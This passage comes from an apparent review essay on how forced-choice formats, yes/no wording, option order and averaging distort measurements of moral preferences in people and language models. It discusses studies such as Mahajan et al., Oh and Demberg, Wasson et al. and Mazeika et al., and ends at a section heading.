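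A poster from the previous year, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives detailed figures for five studies, though its samples differ somewhat from those in the paper. In the first study, 305 online workers rated how right or wrong the acts were in six pairs of dilemmas. The direct killing was violent and saved 100 people, and the indirect one saved five. Participants who saw only one kind of act rated direct killing lower, with an average of 0.13 compared with 1.32 for indirect killing. Those who saw both acts on the same page gave them average ratings of 0.59 and 0.50. The change between the two conditions was significant (*p* = 0.010), but the 0.09-point gap in the second condition is so small that it is safer to say the preference for indirect killing disappeared than that it reversed.

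Changing the task produced much larger differences. In the choice task, participants said which of the two acts was more right. In the matching task, they filled in a missing number of lives saved so that the two acts would be equally right. A participant might answer that a direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. That answer implies that the direct killing in the choice task, which saves 100, is more right than the indirect one.

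Direct killing came out as the better act in 60 per cent of pairs under choice and 92 per cent under matching. In the study that used ratings, the figures were 53 per cent for rating and 93 per cent for matching. The gap also appeared within the same people in the last study, where 134 undergraduates did both kinds of task about two weeks apart. The figures there were 53 per cent for choice and rating together and 86 per cent for matching.

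Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment, in response to the task, as they do with many consumer preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews research on other choices that suggests a possible mechanism, in which the more prominent criterion has more influence on choices than on matching. The violence of the direct killing may dominate when people choose, while a blank for a number draws attention to the lives saved. Reversals also occur with less violent material. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025), Lemli and Landy found across three studies with 500 participants that people gave effectiveness more priority over quality of life when matching than when choosing or rating.

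Matching forces an answer too, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the correct procedure and choice as the distorted one. It presupposes that some number of lives would make the acts equally right, and anyone who thinks that no number would do can't honestly fill in the blank. Ratings may not solve the problem either. Choice and rating gave nearly identical results among the undergraduates (54 and 52 per cent), so a researcher who replaces A and B with a seven-point scale may get the same judgment again. Agreement between those two formats doesn't show that a third would produce the same judgment.

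### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Language models are often found to endorse different values in the abstract from those they favour in particular cases. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tests how the answers models are allowed to give affect this finding. It uses 24 models and Chiu and colleagues' (2025) framework of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models.

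A model's stated preferences come from questions about which of two values should take priority. Mahajan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, using five wordings. The model's "revealed" preferences come from 3,000 dilemmas in a collection called AIRiskDilemmas. In each one, the model plays an AI system, such as one monitoring a clinical trial, and chooses between two actions. Another model has identified the values behind each action, and human annotators have checked these labels. The chosen action counts as a win for its values and a loss for those behind the other action. Both measures consist of text answers, which may or may not predict conduct, so "revealed" means less here than in economics, where it refers to actual purchases.

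Each measure yields a ranking of the 16 values, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If no values tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is 16. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. In the forced-choice version, the model had to choose one of the two values or actions. The expanded version added "equal" and "it depends".

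| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

With the new options available, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the models' answers about stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose an action, while some small Mistral models were neutral nearly every time. Mahajan and colleagues left all neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains why the correlation could first rise and then collapse.

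Suppose that a model has a clear view in five of the 15 pairings that involve truthfulness, and favours truthfulness in four of them. It also has a clear view in five of the 15 that involve creativity, but favours creativity in only two. Under forced choice, the model also has to answer the other ten pairings for each value, where accidents of wording may decide the result. If truthfulness wins three of its ten and creativity wins seven, creativity ranks higher, with nine wins out of 15 to truthfulness's seven. If the model can answer "it depends", those ten pairings no longer count, and truthfulness leads by 80 per cent to 40. If the model's clear priorities also guide its choices in the dilemmas, the rankings from the pairings and the dilemmas will then agree better.

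Excluding neutral answers can leave too few results to rank a model's values. A model that answers neutrally 98 per cent of the time makes a choice in only 60 of the 3,000 dilemmas. If each of those set one value against another, each of the 16 values would appear in seven or eight on average, so much of the ranking would be due to chance.

The remaining dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical. A model might choose an answer only when the stakes on one side are overwhelming, as when a lie would save a life. It would then choose against truthfulness in nearly all the recorded dilemmas that involve it, even if it ranks truthfulness high in general, and the correlation could turn negative. A correlation near zero in the last row of the table is therefore weak evidence that a model has no priorities or acts against them.

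The rise to 0.7 is better evidence of real priorities, but it is measured against forced answers to dilemmas, which many models avoided giving when they could. Mahajan and colleagues also swapped the positions of the two values but always listed "equal" as option C and "it depends" as option D, so some of the neutral answers could reflect a preference for those letters or positions.

They also found that more capable models tended to show better agreement under the mixed protocol, which used expanded stated preferences and forced dilemmas (ρ = 0.58 across 16 models, *p* = 0.02), but they found no such pattern under the other two protocols. Giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas did not reliably improve agreement, and it made agreement worse for the Claude models.

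### When models ignore the third option

Models don't always hedge when they are allowed to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) put 14 kidney questions to models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with a coin flip as a third option. People chose the coin fairly often in most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Little changed for most models when the coin flip was replaced with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

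Several differences could explain the contrast with Mahajan and colleagues. Most of the models were different. "Privacy or security?" is also easy to answer with "it depends", whereas a respondent choosing between two patients can compare their ages and drinking habits. And flipping a coin still determines which patient gets the kidney, while answering "it depends" commits the respondent to nothing. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

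A model's failure to use a neutral option is weak evidence that it has a firm preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes non-moral selection problems in which "none of the above" is sometimes the correct answer. All four models tested avoided that option whenever a solution existed. When no solution existed and the option was therefore correct, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3 per cent.

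Training can make neutral answers more common without making them more appropriate. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on human decisions about kidney allocation. The models, which had never chosen to flip a coin before, then did so often. But more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the human participant had made a definite choice, and they did not flip the coin in more than three-quarters of the cases where the participant had.

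### "No" to both questions

Many moral questions allow only "yes" or "no" as an answer, which creates a further ambiguity. 404 Media, a technology news site, gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? A respondent who answers "no" to both questions has rejected both courses of action.

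The example illustrates a result that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They asked models to predict or advise on people's decisions, so strictly speaking they did not measure what the models themselves would do. In their first study, the models and 285 people in the United States responded to 22 situations. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that 13 of these were moral dilemmas and nine were conflicts between self-interest and the common good, and that the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

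In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, favouring inaction over action. Dolan reports that they preferred inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. Some of this bias could reflect a defensible moral view, such as Foot's view that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, but her principle does not explain why the preference held in both cases.

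A second study, with 474 people, repeated the result and found that most of the models, but not the people, were also biased towards "no". The models' advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" stood for the other course of action. Both biases reappeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and another 491 people.

No moral view can justify giving opposite advice about the same situation when the question changes from "Do you leave?" to "Do you stay?". A bias toward inaction and a bias toward answering "no" can be hard to tell apart with a single question. If a model answers "no" to "Would you close Gate 4?", the answer may reflect a disposition to spare the worker in the side tunnel, a bias toward inaction, or a bias toward answering "no". Asking "Would you leave Gate 4 open?" would separate the last explanation from the other two.

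In the final study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur. They infer that the biases probably come from chatbot training. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models of about the same age, also found a bias towards "no". When "yes" and "no" replaced neutral A/B labels in English questions, answers on the "no" side became 31 to 203 per cent more frequent, depending on the model.

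Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. The basic measurement uses a pair of opposite questions. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when "yes" endorses it, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋ and stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of closing Gate 4?" in 30 per cent of runs, and "no" to "Do you oppose closing Gate 4?" in 90 per cent. The bias is −0.6, a strong tendency to answer "no", and the stance is 0.2, slightly in favour of closing the gate. A researcher who asked only the first question would report 30 per cent support, and one who asked only the second would report 90 per cent.

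Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had the largest bias at −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the answer word and the rest to its position on the page. With reasoning on, the bias shrank by 0.70. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased in the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang used neutral labels and balanced their order and meaning, Luna still had a bias of 0.42, on a scale that runs to 1, towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In the ordinary test, this may have cancelled out a bias towards the word "no". Current models thus do not all have the same bias, and reversing the question detects only some of their biases. Each estimate is based on at most 18 dilemmas, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

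### The case for forcing a choice

Forced choices are still better than open questions at revealing a model's priorities. When asked how important honesty, kindness and privacy are, two models with opposite priorities can both answer that all three are very important. Their answers will differ only when the models cannot satisfy every value at once, so researchers have to put the values in conflict to learn the models' priorities. Mahajan and colleagues accept this argument, although much of their paper is about the damage forced answers do.

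A neutral answer can also be a way to avoid the question. Developers may have trained a model to sound balanced on moral matters, so "it depends" may reflect that training rather than the model's priorities. People who flipped a coin in the kidney study seem to have had leanings that the forced question brought out. Psychologists who study perception rely on the same effect. A listener who claims to have heard nothing may still guess better than chance which of two intervals contained a faint tone. But the researcher in that experiment knows where the tone was, while a moral dilemma offers no such check on whether the forced answer came from a faint preference or from a habit of picking the first option.

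Some evidence suggests that the order of a model's preferences can survive the addition of a neutral option. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models had to choose between conflicting information from different kinds of source. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order. In the tests of social bias in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), models' answers also closely followed the forced-choice pattern when they took a side. But use of the neutral option varied widely, and one Llama model chose it in 99.5 per cent of comparisons from one benchmark and 1.4 per cent of those from another. Neither study used moral dilemmas, and the sharp rise in correlation found by Mahajan and colleagues suggests that rankings of abstract values are less robust.

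Researchers can also ask for a decision in free text. Huang described the two courses of action and let models say in their own words what they would do. Two other families of models then classified the replies. Both found a definite decision in 97.5 per cent of about 23,000 replies, and whenever both found one, they agreed on which course the model had chosen. The decisions also agreed well with separate ratings of the two courses (median correlation 0.87). So at least on these familiar dilemmas, models usually take a side without being given lettered options. Free-text replies can also include a third course of action that the researcher did not think of.

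Whether a researcher should demand a decision depends on the situation the claim is about. Sometimes failing to decide has the same result as choosing. If the surge reaches the five workers while the model is still explaining that the answer depends on the circumstances, Gate 4 has stayed open, and discarding that reply as missing data would be misleading. More often, a model at work can ask for information, refuse, or hand the decision to a person. One model might nearly always call the control room before touching a gate, while another might close it immediately. If both answer "A" when they have to pick a letter, the forced choice hides the difference that the city's engineers would most want to know about.

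## Order effects and rankings built from many answers

In forced-choice studies, people usually judge several vignettes in a row, and a language model may answer thousands of questions, which the researcher uses to rank its values. Both practices assume that neither the earlier questions nor the order of the options affects an answer. With people, this assumption fails in an oddly asymmetric way.

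### Beginning with the footbridge

A scenario-order effect is a change in the answer to one vignette caused by the vignettes before it. In 1996 Petrinovich and O'Neill asked people to rate their agreement with the proposed action in three dilemmas from −5 to +5. The switch case received an average rating of 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came last, after two medical cases in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. The ratings of the medical cases were almost the same in both orders.

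Petrinovich and O'Neill tested all the dilemmas in this set together and found no significant effect. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the data by comparing the switch ratings directly. With 59 participants, order accounted for 7 per cent of the variance in those ratings (η² = 0.07). In another of Petrinovich and O'Neill's sets, which contained only trolley cases, order accounted for 13 per cent of the variance in the switch case and had no significant effect on the footbridge case. Lanteri and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 2008. In their study, 94 per cent of people accepted turning the trolley when that case came first and 78 per cent when it followed the footbridge case, while 46 per cent accepted pushing the man in one order and 48 per cent in the other.

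Wiegmann and colleagues then ran an experiment with 50 participants in Göttingen. A runaway train is heading for three workers, and a railway employee called Karl can save them only by doing something that kills one stranger. The five versions of Karl's action ranged from pushing the stranger off a bridge to redirecting the train with a switch, each differing only a little from the next. Half the participants started with the push and half with the switch. They rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should act and could not go back to change a rating.

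The switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, a difference of nearly one standard deviation (η² = 0.19). The push averaged 2.16 in both orders. Most people who began with the switch approved of using it (17 of 25), while most who ended with it disapproved (also 17 of 25).

Because order affects only one of the two cases, it also distorts the comparison between them. The average gap between ratings of the switch and the push was 1.92 points among participants who started with the switch, but 0.52, nearly three-quarters smaller, among those who started with the push. The sample was small, and Wiegmann and colleagues had designed the sequence to maximize the effect, on the theory that people carry a judgment over more readily between similar cases. Studies that presented the switch immediately after the footbridge found smaller shifts.

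The effect runs in one direction because people who start with a "no" are more likely to keep to it than people who start with a "yes". Of the 20 participants who began by rejecting the push, only three approved of the switch when they reached it. Of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 disapproved of the push when they reached it. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that a prohibition needs a reason in a way that a permission does not. Someone who forbids Karl to push the stranger may think "you must not kill an innocent person", and that rule also forbids using the switch. Someone who lets him use the switch may not look for a rule at all, and so has none to apply to the push. They also consider an emotional explanation based on Greene's work, in which the reaction to the push is too strong for any earlier answer to soften. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations,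 and both may be right.

The people whose answers shifted may have had a good reason, if the footbridge case taught them something about killing that they then applied to the switch. The Göttingen experiment cannot rule this out, since participants who saw the footbridge case last could not revise their answers about the switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) are less forgiving in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, where they assume that hardly anyone thinks one *ought* to judge case A worse than case B when A comes first but not when B does. To the extent that people's judgments come from stable general principles, the order of the cases should make no difference.

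Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether order affects professional philosophers less than other academics and non-academics. Their study bears on the expertise defence, which holds that experiments on lay people do not show that trained philosophers' intuitions are equally unreliable. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, describes this defence. Order influenced moral philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's, including in trolley cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the effect in philosophers again in a 2015 study.

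### The order of the options

A researcher who studies language models can eliminate the effects of scenario order by starting a new conversation for each vignette. A model's answer depends on its context, the text it is given, and a new conversation contains no earlier vignettes. With people, this takes a new participant for each judgment. Wiegmann and colleagues needed 100 students for a pilot study in which each student rated one of the five cases. A fresh context may be untypical, however, because models in use often have a long history in their context.

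Option order is harder to avoid, since two options have to appear in some sequence. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that it can greatly affect the results. They repeated Takemoto's study, which had given language models dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, with the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Using 50,000 dilemmas and Llama 2 7B, one of the models Takemoto had tested, they got nearly the same results. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or declined to choose, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

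That was puzzling, because a model that always picks the same label should show no preferences. It happened because Takemoto's program had not balanced the labels when it generated the dilemmas. Where the two groups differed in size, "Case 1" was the option that favoured the larger group about 75 per cent of the time. A model that always answers "Case 1" would therefore spare the larger group in 75 per cent of these dilemmas and the smaller one in 25 per cent. The usual measure of preference, the difference between the two probabilities, would be 0.5 in favour of saving more people. If new labels made the model always pick the other option, the measure would become −0.5, even though the model ignored the number of people in both versions. The same imbalance affected species, age, social status, fitness and gender. In the dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, each group always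 had the same label.

Oh and Demberg generated a new set of dilemmas in which each attribute was equally likely to appear under either label. On this set, one version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" 99 per cent of the time and showed almost no other preferences. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, still preferred some groups to others, but these preferences often differed from those Takemoto had reported.

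Oh and Demberg then tested whether small changes to the prompt would alter those preferences. They wrote 16 versions that should all get the same answer, by combining eight formats with the two kinds of label. The table gives the percentage of answers that differed from those to the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
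| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 19.8 |
| The two scenarios change places | 51.7 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 19.3 |
| The labels change places, so "Case 2" comes first | 65.0 | 10.0 | 38.8 | 36.7 |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes a question | 69.0 | 8.8 | 30.2 | 11.3 |
| *Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 versions* | *0* | *0.01* | *1.28* | *12.61* |

The bottom row uses a very strict standard, which makes even the largest of the four models look bad. For Llama 3.1 70B, the 15 changed prompts altered about 21 per cent of answers on average. If those changes had been scattered at random, only about 3 per cent of dilemmas would have kept the same answer throughout. The actual figure is four times as high, so the changes must be concentrated in some dilemmas, while the model answers others fairly steadily. It was steadiest when choosing between more and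 fewer lives or between people and pets.

To check that the models understood the task, Oh and Demberg also gave them an easy version, in which one option kills the pedestrians and the other spares everyone. With the "Case" labels, all four models chose correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so about 99 per cent of the time. Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models can follow the instructions but cannot do the moral reasoning, which goes further than the evidence. Even on the easy version, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 prompts only 64.5 per cent of the time, so a good part of its inconsistency has to do with odd formats, such as a list that starts with "(B)". And something trivial may well tip a respondent that finds a dilemma nearly balanced, whether or not it can reason. Either way, their practical advice holds that experimenters should balance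 the options and report how the results change from one prompt to another.

### What an average over both orders conceals

The usual remedy for option-order effects is to average over both layouts, as in the storm-tunnel example. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the model chooses option *x* when *x* comes first, and *p*₂ the probability when it comes second. Then

preference for *x* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

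Averaging the two orders removes the position effect exactly if position always adds the same amount to whichever option comes first. But suppose a model picks the first option 90 per cent of the time, whatever the options are. Then *p*₁ is 0.9, *p*₂ is 0.1 and the average is 0.5. A model that considers both options carefully and favours neither also averages 0.5, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ both at 0.5.

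If a control system always lists Gate 4 before Gate 5, the model with the position habit will close Gate 4 nine times out of ten, while the balanced model will close each gate about half the time. Averages other than 0.5 can be ambiguous too. An average of 0.75 could come from a model that chooses *x* three times in four in either layout, or from one that always chooses it when it comes first and half the time when it comes second. Researchers can remove the ambiguity by publishing *p*₁ − *p*₂ next to the average, which requires no additional data.

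### Testing whether answers form a ranking

Many studies combine such averages into a ranking of values, which is possible only if the choices are transitive. Suppose a respondent thinks it worse to run over a squirrel on purpose than to cheat strangers at cards, and worse to cheat at cards than to break a curfew. It should then think running over the squirrel is worse than breaking the curfew. If it makes the opposite choice, the three choices form a cycle, and no ranking by wrongness is consistent with all of them.

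Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such cycles in the choices of five models. They used one-sentence vignettes of wrongdoing from a published set, each violating one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They sorted the vignettes into six blocks by how wrong people had found them. Each block had one vignette for each principle, which gave 21 pairs. For every pair, a model had to reply with the number of the morally worse situation. Each block ran once with the pairs in their original order and once with every pair reversed, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets across the five models.

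Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2", rather than sampling repeated answers, and scaled the two probabilities to add up to one. Then they checked each set of probabilities against three definitions of having a ranking.

- Under the *weak utility model*, there is a single ranking, and in every pair the respondent chooses the higher-ranked item with a probability of at least 1/2.
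- The *high certainty model* is the same, except that the probability must be at least 9/10.
- Under the *general random utility model*, the respondent has several complete rankings and draws one of them each time it chooses. With three items, the probabilities fit this description if P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) lies between 0 and 1. With seven items that condition is not sufficient, so the researchers checked whether some mixture of all 5,040 possible rankings could produce the probabilities.

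The random utility model allows some majority cycles. Suppose a respondent uses the ranking *x*, *y*, *z* 40 per cent of the time, and the rankings *y*, *z*, *x*; *z*, *x*, *y*; and *z*, *y*, *x* 20 per cent of the time each. It will choose *x* over *y* in 60 per cent of cases, *y* over *z* in 60 per cent, and *z* over *x* in 60 per cent. No single ranking fits all three majority preferences, although each ranking the respondent uses is consistent. A committee whose members hold different rankings can produce the same result by majority vote.

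| Model | Weak utility (of 12 sets) | High certainty (of 12) | Random utility (of 12) | Average of all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Has a ranking |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Has a ranking |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Has a ranking |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Has a ranking |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | No ranking |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

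Wasson and colleagues call the structure in these answers partial and unstable, but 36 transitive sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven items allow about 2.1 million patterns of choices, and only 0.24 per cent of them are transitive. The test is also strict, because a set fails if even one of its 35 groups of three forms a cycle, however narrow the margins. Both of GPT-5.2's failures came from a single group of three, in which a member of staff interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her bulldog, and a retired general says he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek's choices formed a cycle over the same three vignettes, also in both orders. A respondent with no real view about which of these is worst, and no way to say so, could easily give answers that form a cycle.

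Reversing the pairs had a larger effect. In 26 of the 30 comparisons between an original block and its reversed version, either the ranking changed or the cycles that prevented a ranking changed. In eight comparisons, the choices fitted a single ranking in one order but not in the other. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks and DeepSeek for one, while the other three models never did.

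Llama 4's rankings in the fifth block are the most striking example. With the original order, it ranked the offences, from worst to least bad, as sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty. With the pairs reversed, it ranked them loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity. The second list reverses the first, except that authority ranks worse than emotional care on both. The model therefore favoured the option in the same position both times in 20 of the 21 pairs. Whipping a pony for breaking out of its pen, the physical care offence, moved from second-worst to second-mildest.

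Yet both of these sets passed the test for a single ranking. A model can pass just by favoring one position. Suppose a researcher always lists the principles in alphabetical order within a pair, and a model always answers "1". Authority will beat everything, the next principle will beat everything except authority, and so on down the alphabet. The model will pass all three tests with perfect certainty, whatever the vignettes contain. Wasson and colleagues say that a ranking is necessary for weighing moral values but doesn't prove that any weighing took place. A position habit can produce a ranking without any weighing, and a researcher who runs only one order can't detect it.

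### How averaging creates a ranking

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, most of this disorder disappeared. The averages for GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok each fitted both a single ranking and the random utility model, though none reached the 9/10 standard. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as had most people in an earlier study. Anyone who saw only the averages might conclude that four companies had independently built models with stable and rather human moral priorities.

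A made-up example shows how an average can have a ranking that its parts lack.

| | P(*x* over *y*) | P(*y* over *z*) | P(*x* over *z*) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle: *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, *z* beats *x* |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle: *y* beats *x*, *z* beats *y*, *x* beats *z* |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Ranking: *x*, *y*, *z* |

The two cycles run in opposite directions. For each pair, one set favours the alphabetically earlier item strongly (0.9) and the other favours the later item weakly (0.6), so the average favours the earlier item in every pair and has no cycle. The average also fits the random utility model, although neither set does. The model requires P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) to lie between 0 and 1, and the sum is 1.4 for the first set, −0.1 for the second and 0.65 for the average.

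Averaging can also destroy a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of probabilities for choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *x* over *z*. The first set, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, gives the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*. The second, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, gives *y*, *z*, *x*. Their average, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, is a cycle. If every set fits the random utility model, however, so does their average, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. A researcher who tests only the average will still sometimes find that it fits the model when none of the sets does.

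Gemini is the clearest real case. None of its 12 sets fitted the random utility model, but their average did, and the averaged ranking differed from each of the six rankings Gemini had produced. In Wasson and colleagues' own tables, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth block, which contradicts their broader claim that averaging produced rankings that matched no individual set. For GPT-5.2, the average is a reasonable summary of fairly similar rankings.

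Another defence of averaging is that psychological questionnaires also combine answers to different items, on the theory that the quirks of single items cancel out and a common tendency remains. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, so most of these models probably have a tendency of this kind. Whether an averaged ranking deserves to be called the model's ranking, rather than a summary of the collected answers, depends on how well it predicts the model's choices in a new set of vignettes in a single fixed order.

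The study supports only limited conclusions because the researchers used human judgments to assign vignettes to principles and did not check that the models saw them the same way. Each set also ranks seven particular acts rather than seven principles, so a model may sensibly put sanctity near the top when the vignette is about sex with a dead body and near the bottom when it is milder. Human raters found the physical-care vignette worse than the loyalty one in every block, so the models may have put physical care above loyalty because the act was more severe.

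The most important limit is that all five models had to answer immediately. The researchers needed the probabilities of the first token, so they switched off reasoning, the text that many current models write for themselves before they reply. They also had to leave out Anthropic's models, because Anthropic does not provide these probabilities. Other studies have found that models reach different conclusions when they can elaborate first. In Huang's work on yes–no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its bias once its reasoning was on, which suggests that the difference could be large. Wasson and colleagues regard the effect of reasoning on transitivity as an open question. Their results describe the immediate responses of five models from 2025, and many of the forced-choice studies also make their models answer immediately.

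### When order-dependent answers count as indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew a far more confident conclusion from forced choices. They argue that large language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them in both orders, usually with ten samples for each prompt. Then they looked for utilities, numbers that say how much a model values each outcome, that would reproduce the choices. In their formula every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

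P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between two averages into a probability. A good fit means that the choices behave as if they came from one underlying scale. The fit improved with the size of the model. The share of triples that formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples.

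This seems to contradict Wasson and colleagues, but the two results are closer than they look. If 1 per cent of triples formed cycles, independently of each other, a set of seven items with its 35 triples would still contain at least one cycle about 30 per cent of the time. Wasson and colleagues would fail every such set. The materials differ as well. Almost any respondent will prefer the kayak to the asteroid, and comparisons as easy as this rarely produce cycles, however erratic the respondent may be about close calls. Within one of Wasson's blocks, by contrast, people had rated the acts as roughly equally wrong. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders before they counted cycles, so their figure does not show how coherent the choices are in either order alone. (They did not average over different versions of the items, as Wasson and colleagues did, and so there was less room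 for an artefact.)

The same difference in materials may explain why changing the labels hardly mattered in Mazeika and colleagues' study. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with several kinds of label, seven languages, typing errors and reworded questions, and the resulting utilities correlated strongly. Oh and Demberg instead counted how often single answers changed. When outcomes range from kayaks to asteroids, the overall scale can stay almost the same while many close comparisons flip. Mazeika and colleagues also put the question after long stretches of code, and the utilities again barely moved. This is some reassurance about models with a long history in their context, but code about chart labels is unrelated to the question, whereas the footbridge case changes people's answers to the switch case because the two are alike.

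Mazeika and colleagues found order-dependent answers even in the best models they tested. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format does not allow "equal". For example, GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Order thus determined its answer only between the two clear preferences, where one would expect a tie. They also found that the utilities predicted held-out choices better when they averaged over both orders, which counted "always A" as 50–50.

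The car example is good evidence that a position habit can coexist with real preferences. The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence for the claim about indifference, because averaging removes a position effect whatever causes it. Averaging would help just as much if the model slightly preferred the car but its habit of answering "A" overrode that preference. Indifference is also unlikely to explain all of Llama 4's answers in the fifth block of Wasson's study, because the model would have to be indifferent between nearly every pair of seven different offences.

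A finer test would raise the sum in small steps, whereas Mazeika and colleagues more than tripled it. An indifferent respondent should switch at the first step, but a torn one need not. If the model kept answering "A" in both orders at $3,500, $5,000 and $7,000, it could not be indifferent at all of those amounts, because that would mean valuing $3,000 and $7,000 equally. It would more probably have no settled way of comparing cars with money over that range, in which case the 50–50 average would put a precise number on a preference that did not exist.

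## What a choice is taken to show about moral principles

Even if a model closes Gate 4 in nearly every run, in both layouts and under every pair of labels, the researcher still has to decide what the choice shows. Many studies classify sacrificing one person to save several as "utilitarian" and refusing to do so as "deontological". Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they have the best consequences.

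A utilitarian would close the gate, but so would many people who aren't utilitarians. The storm tunnel resembles the switch case, and Foot and Thomson both accepted turning a runaway vehicle onto one person, for reasons involving duties and rights. The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" fit the footbridge case better, since deontologists generally forbid the push, but they can mislead there too.

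### Callous and impartial reasons for the same answer

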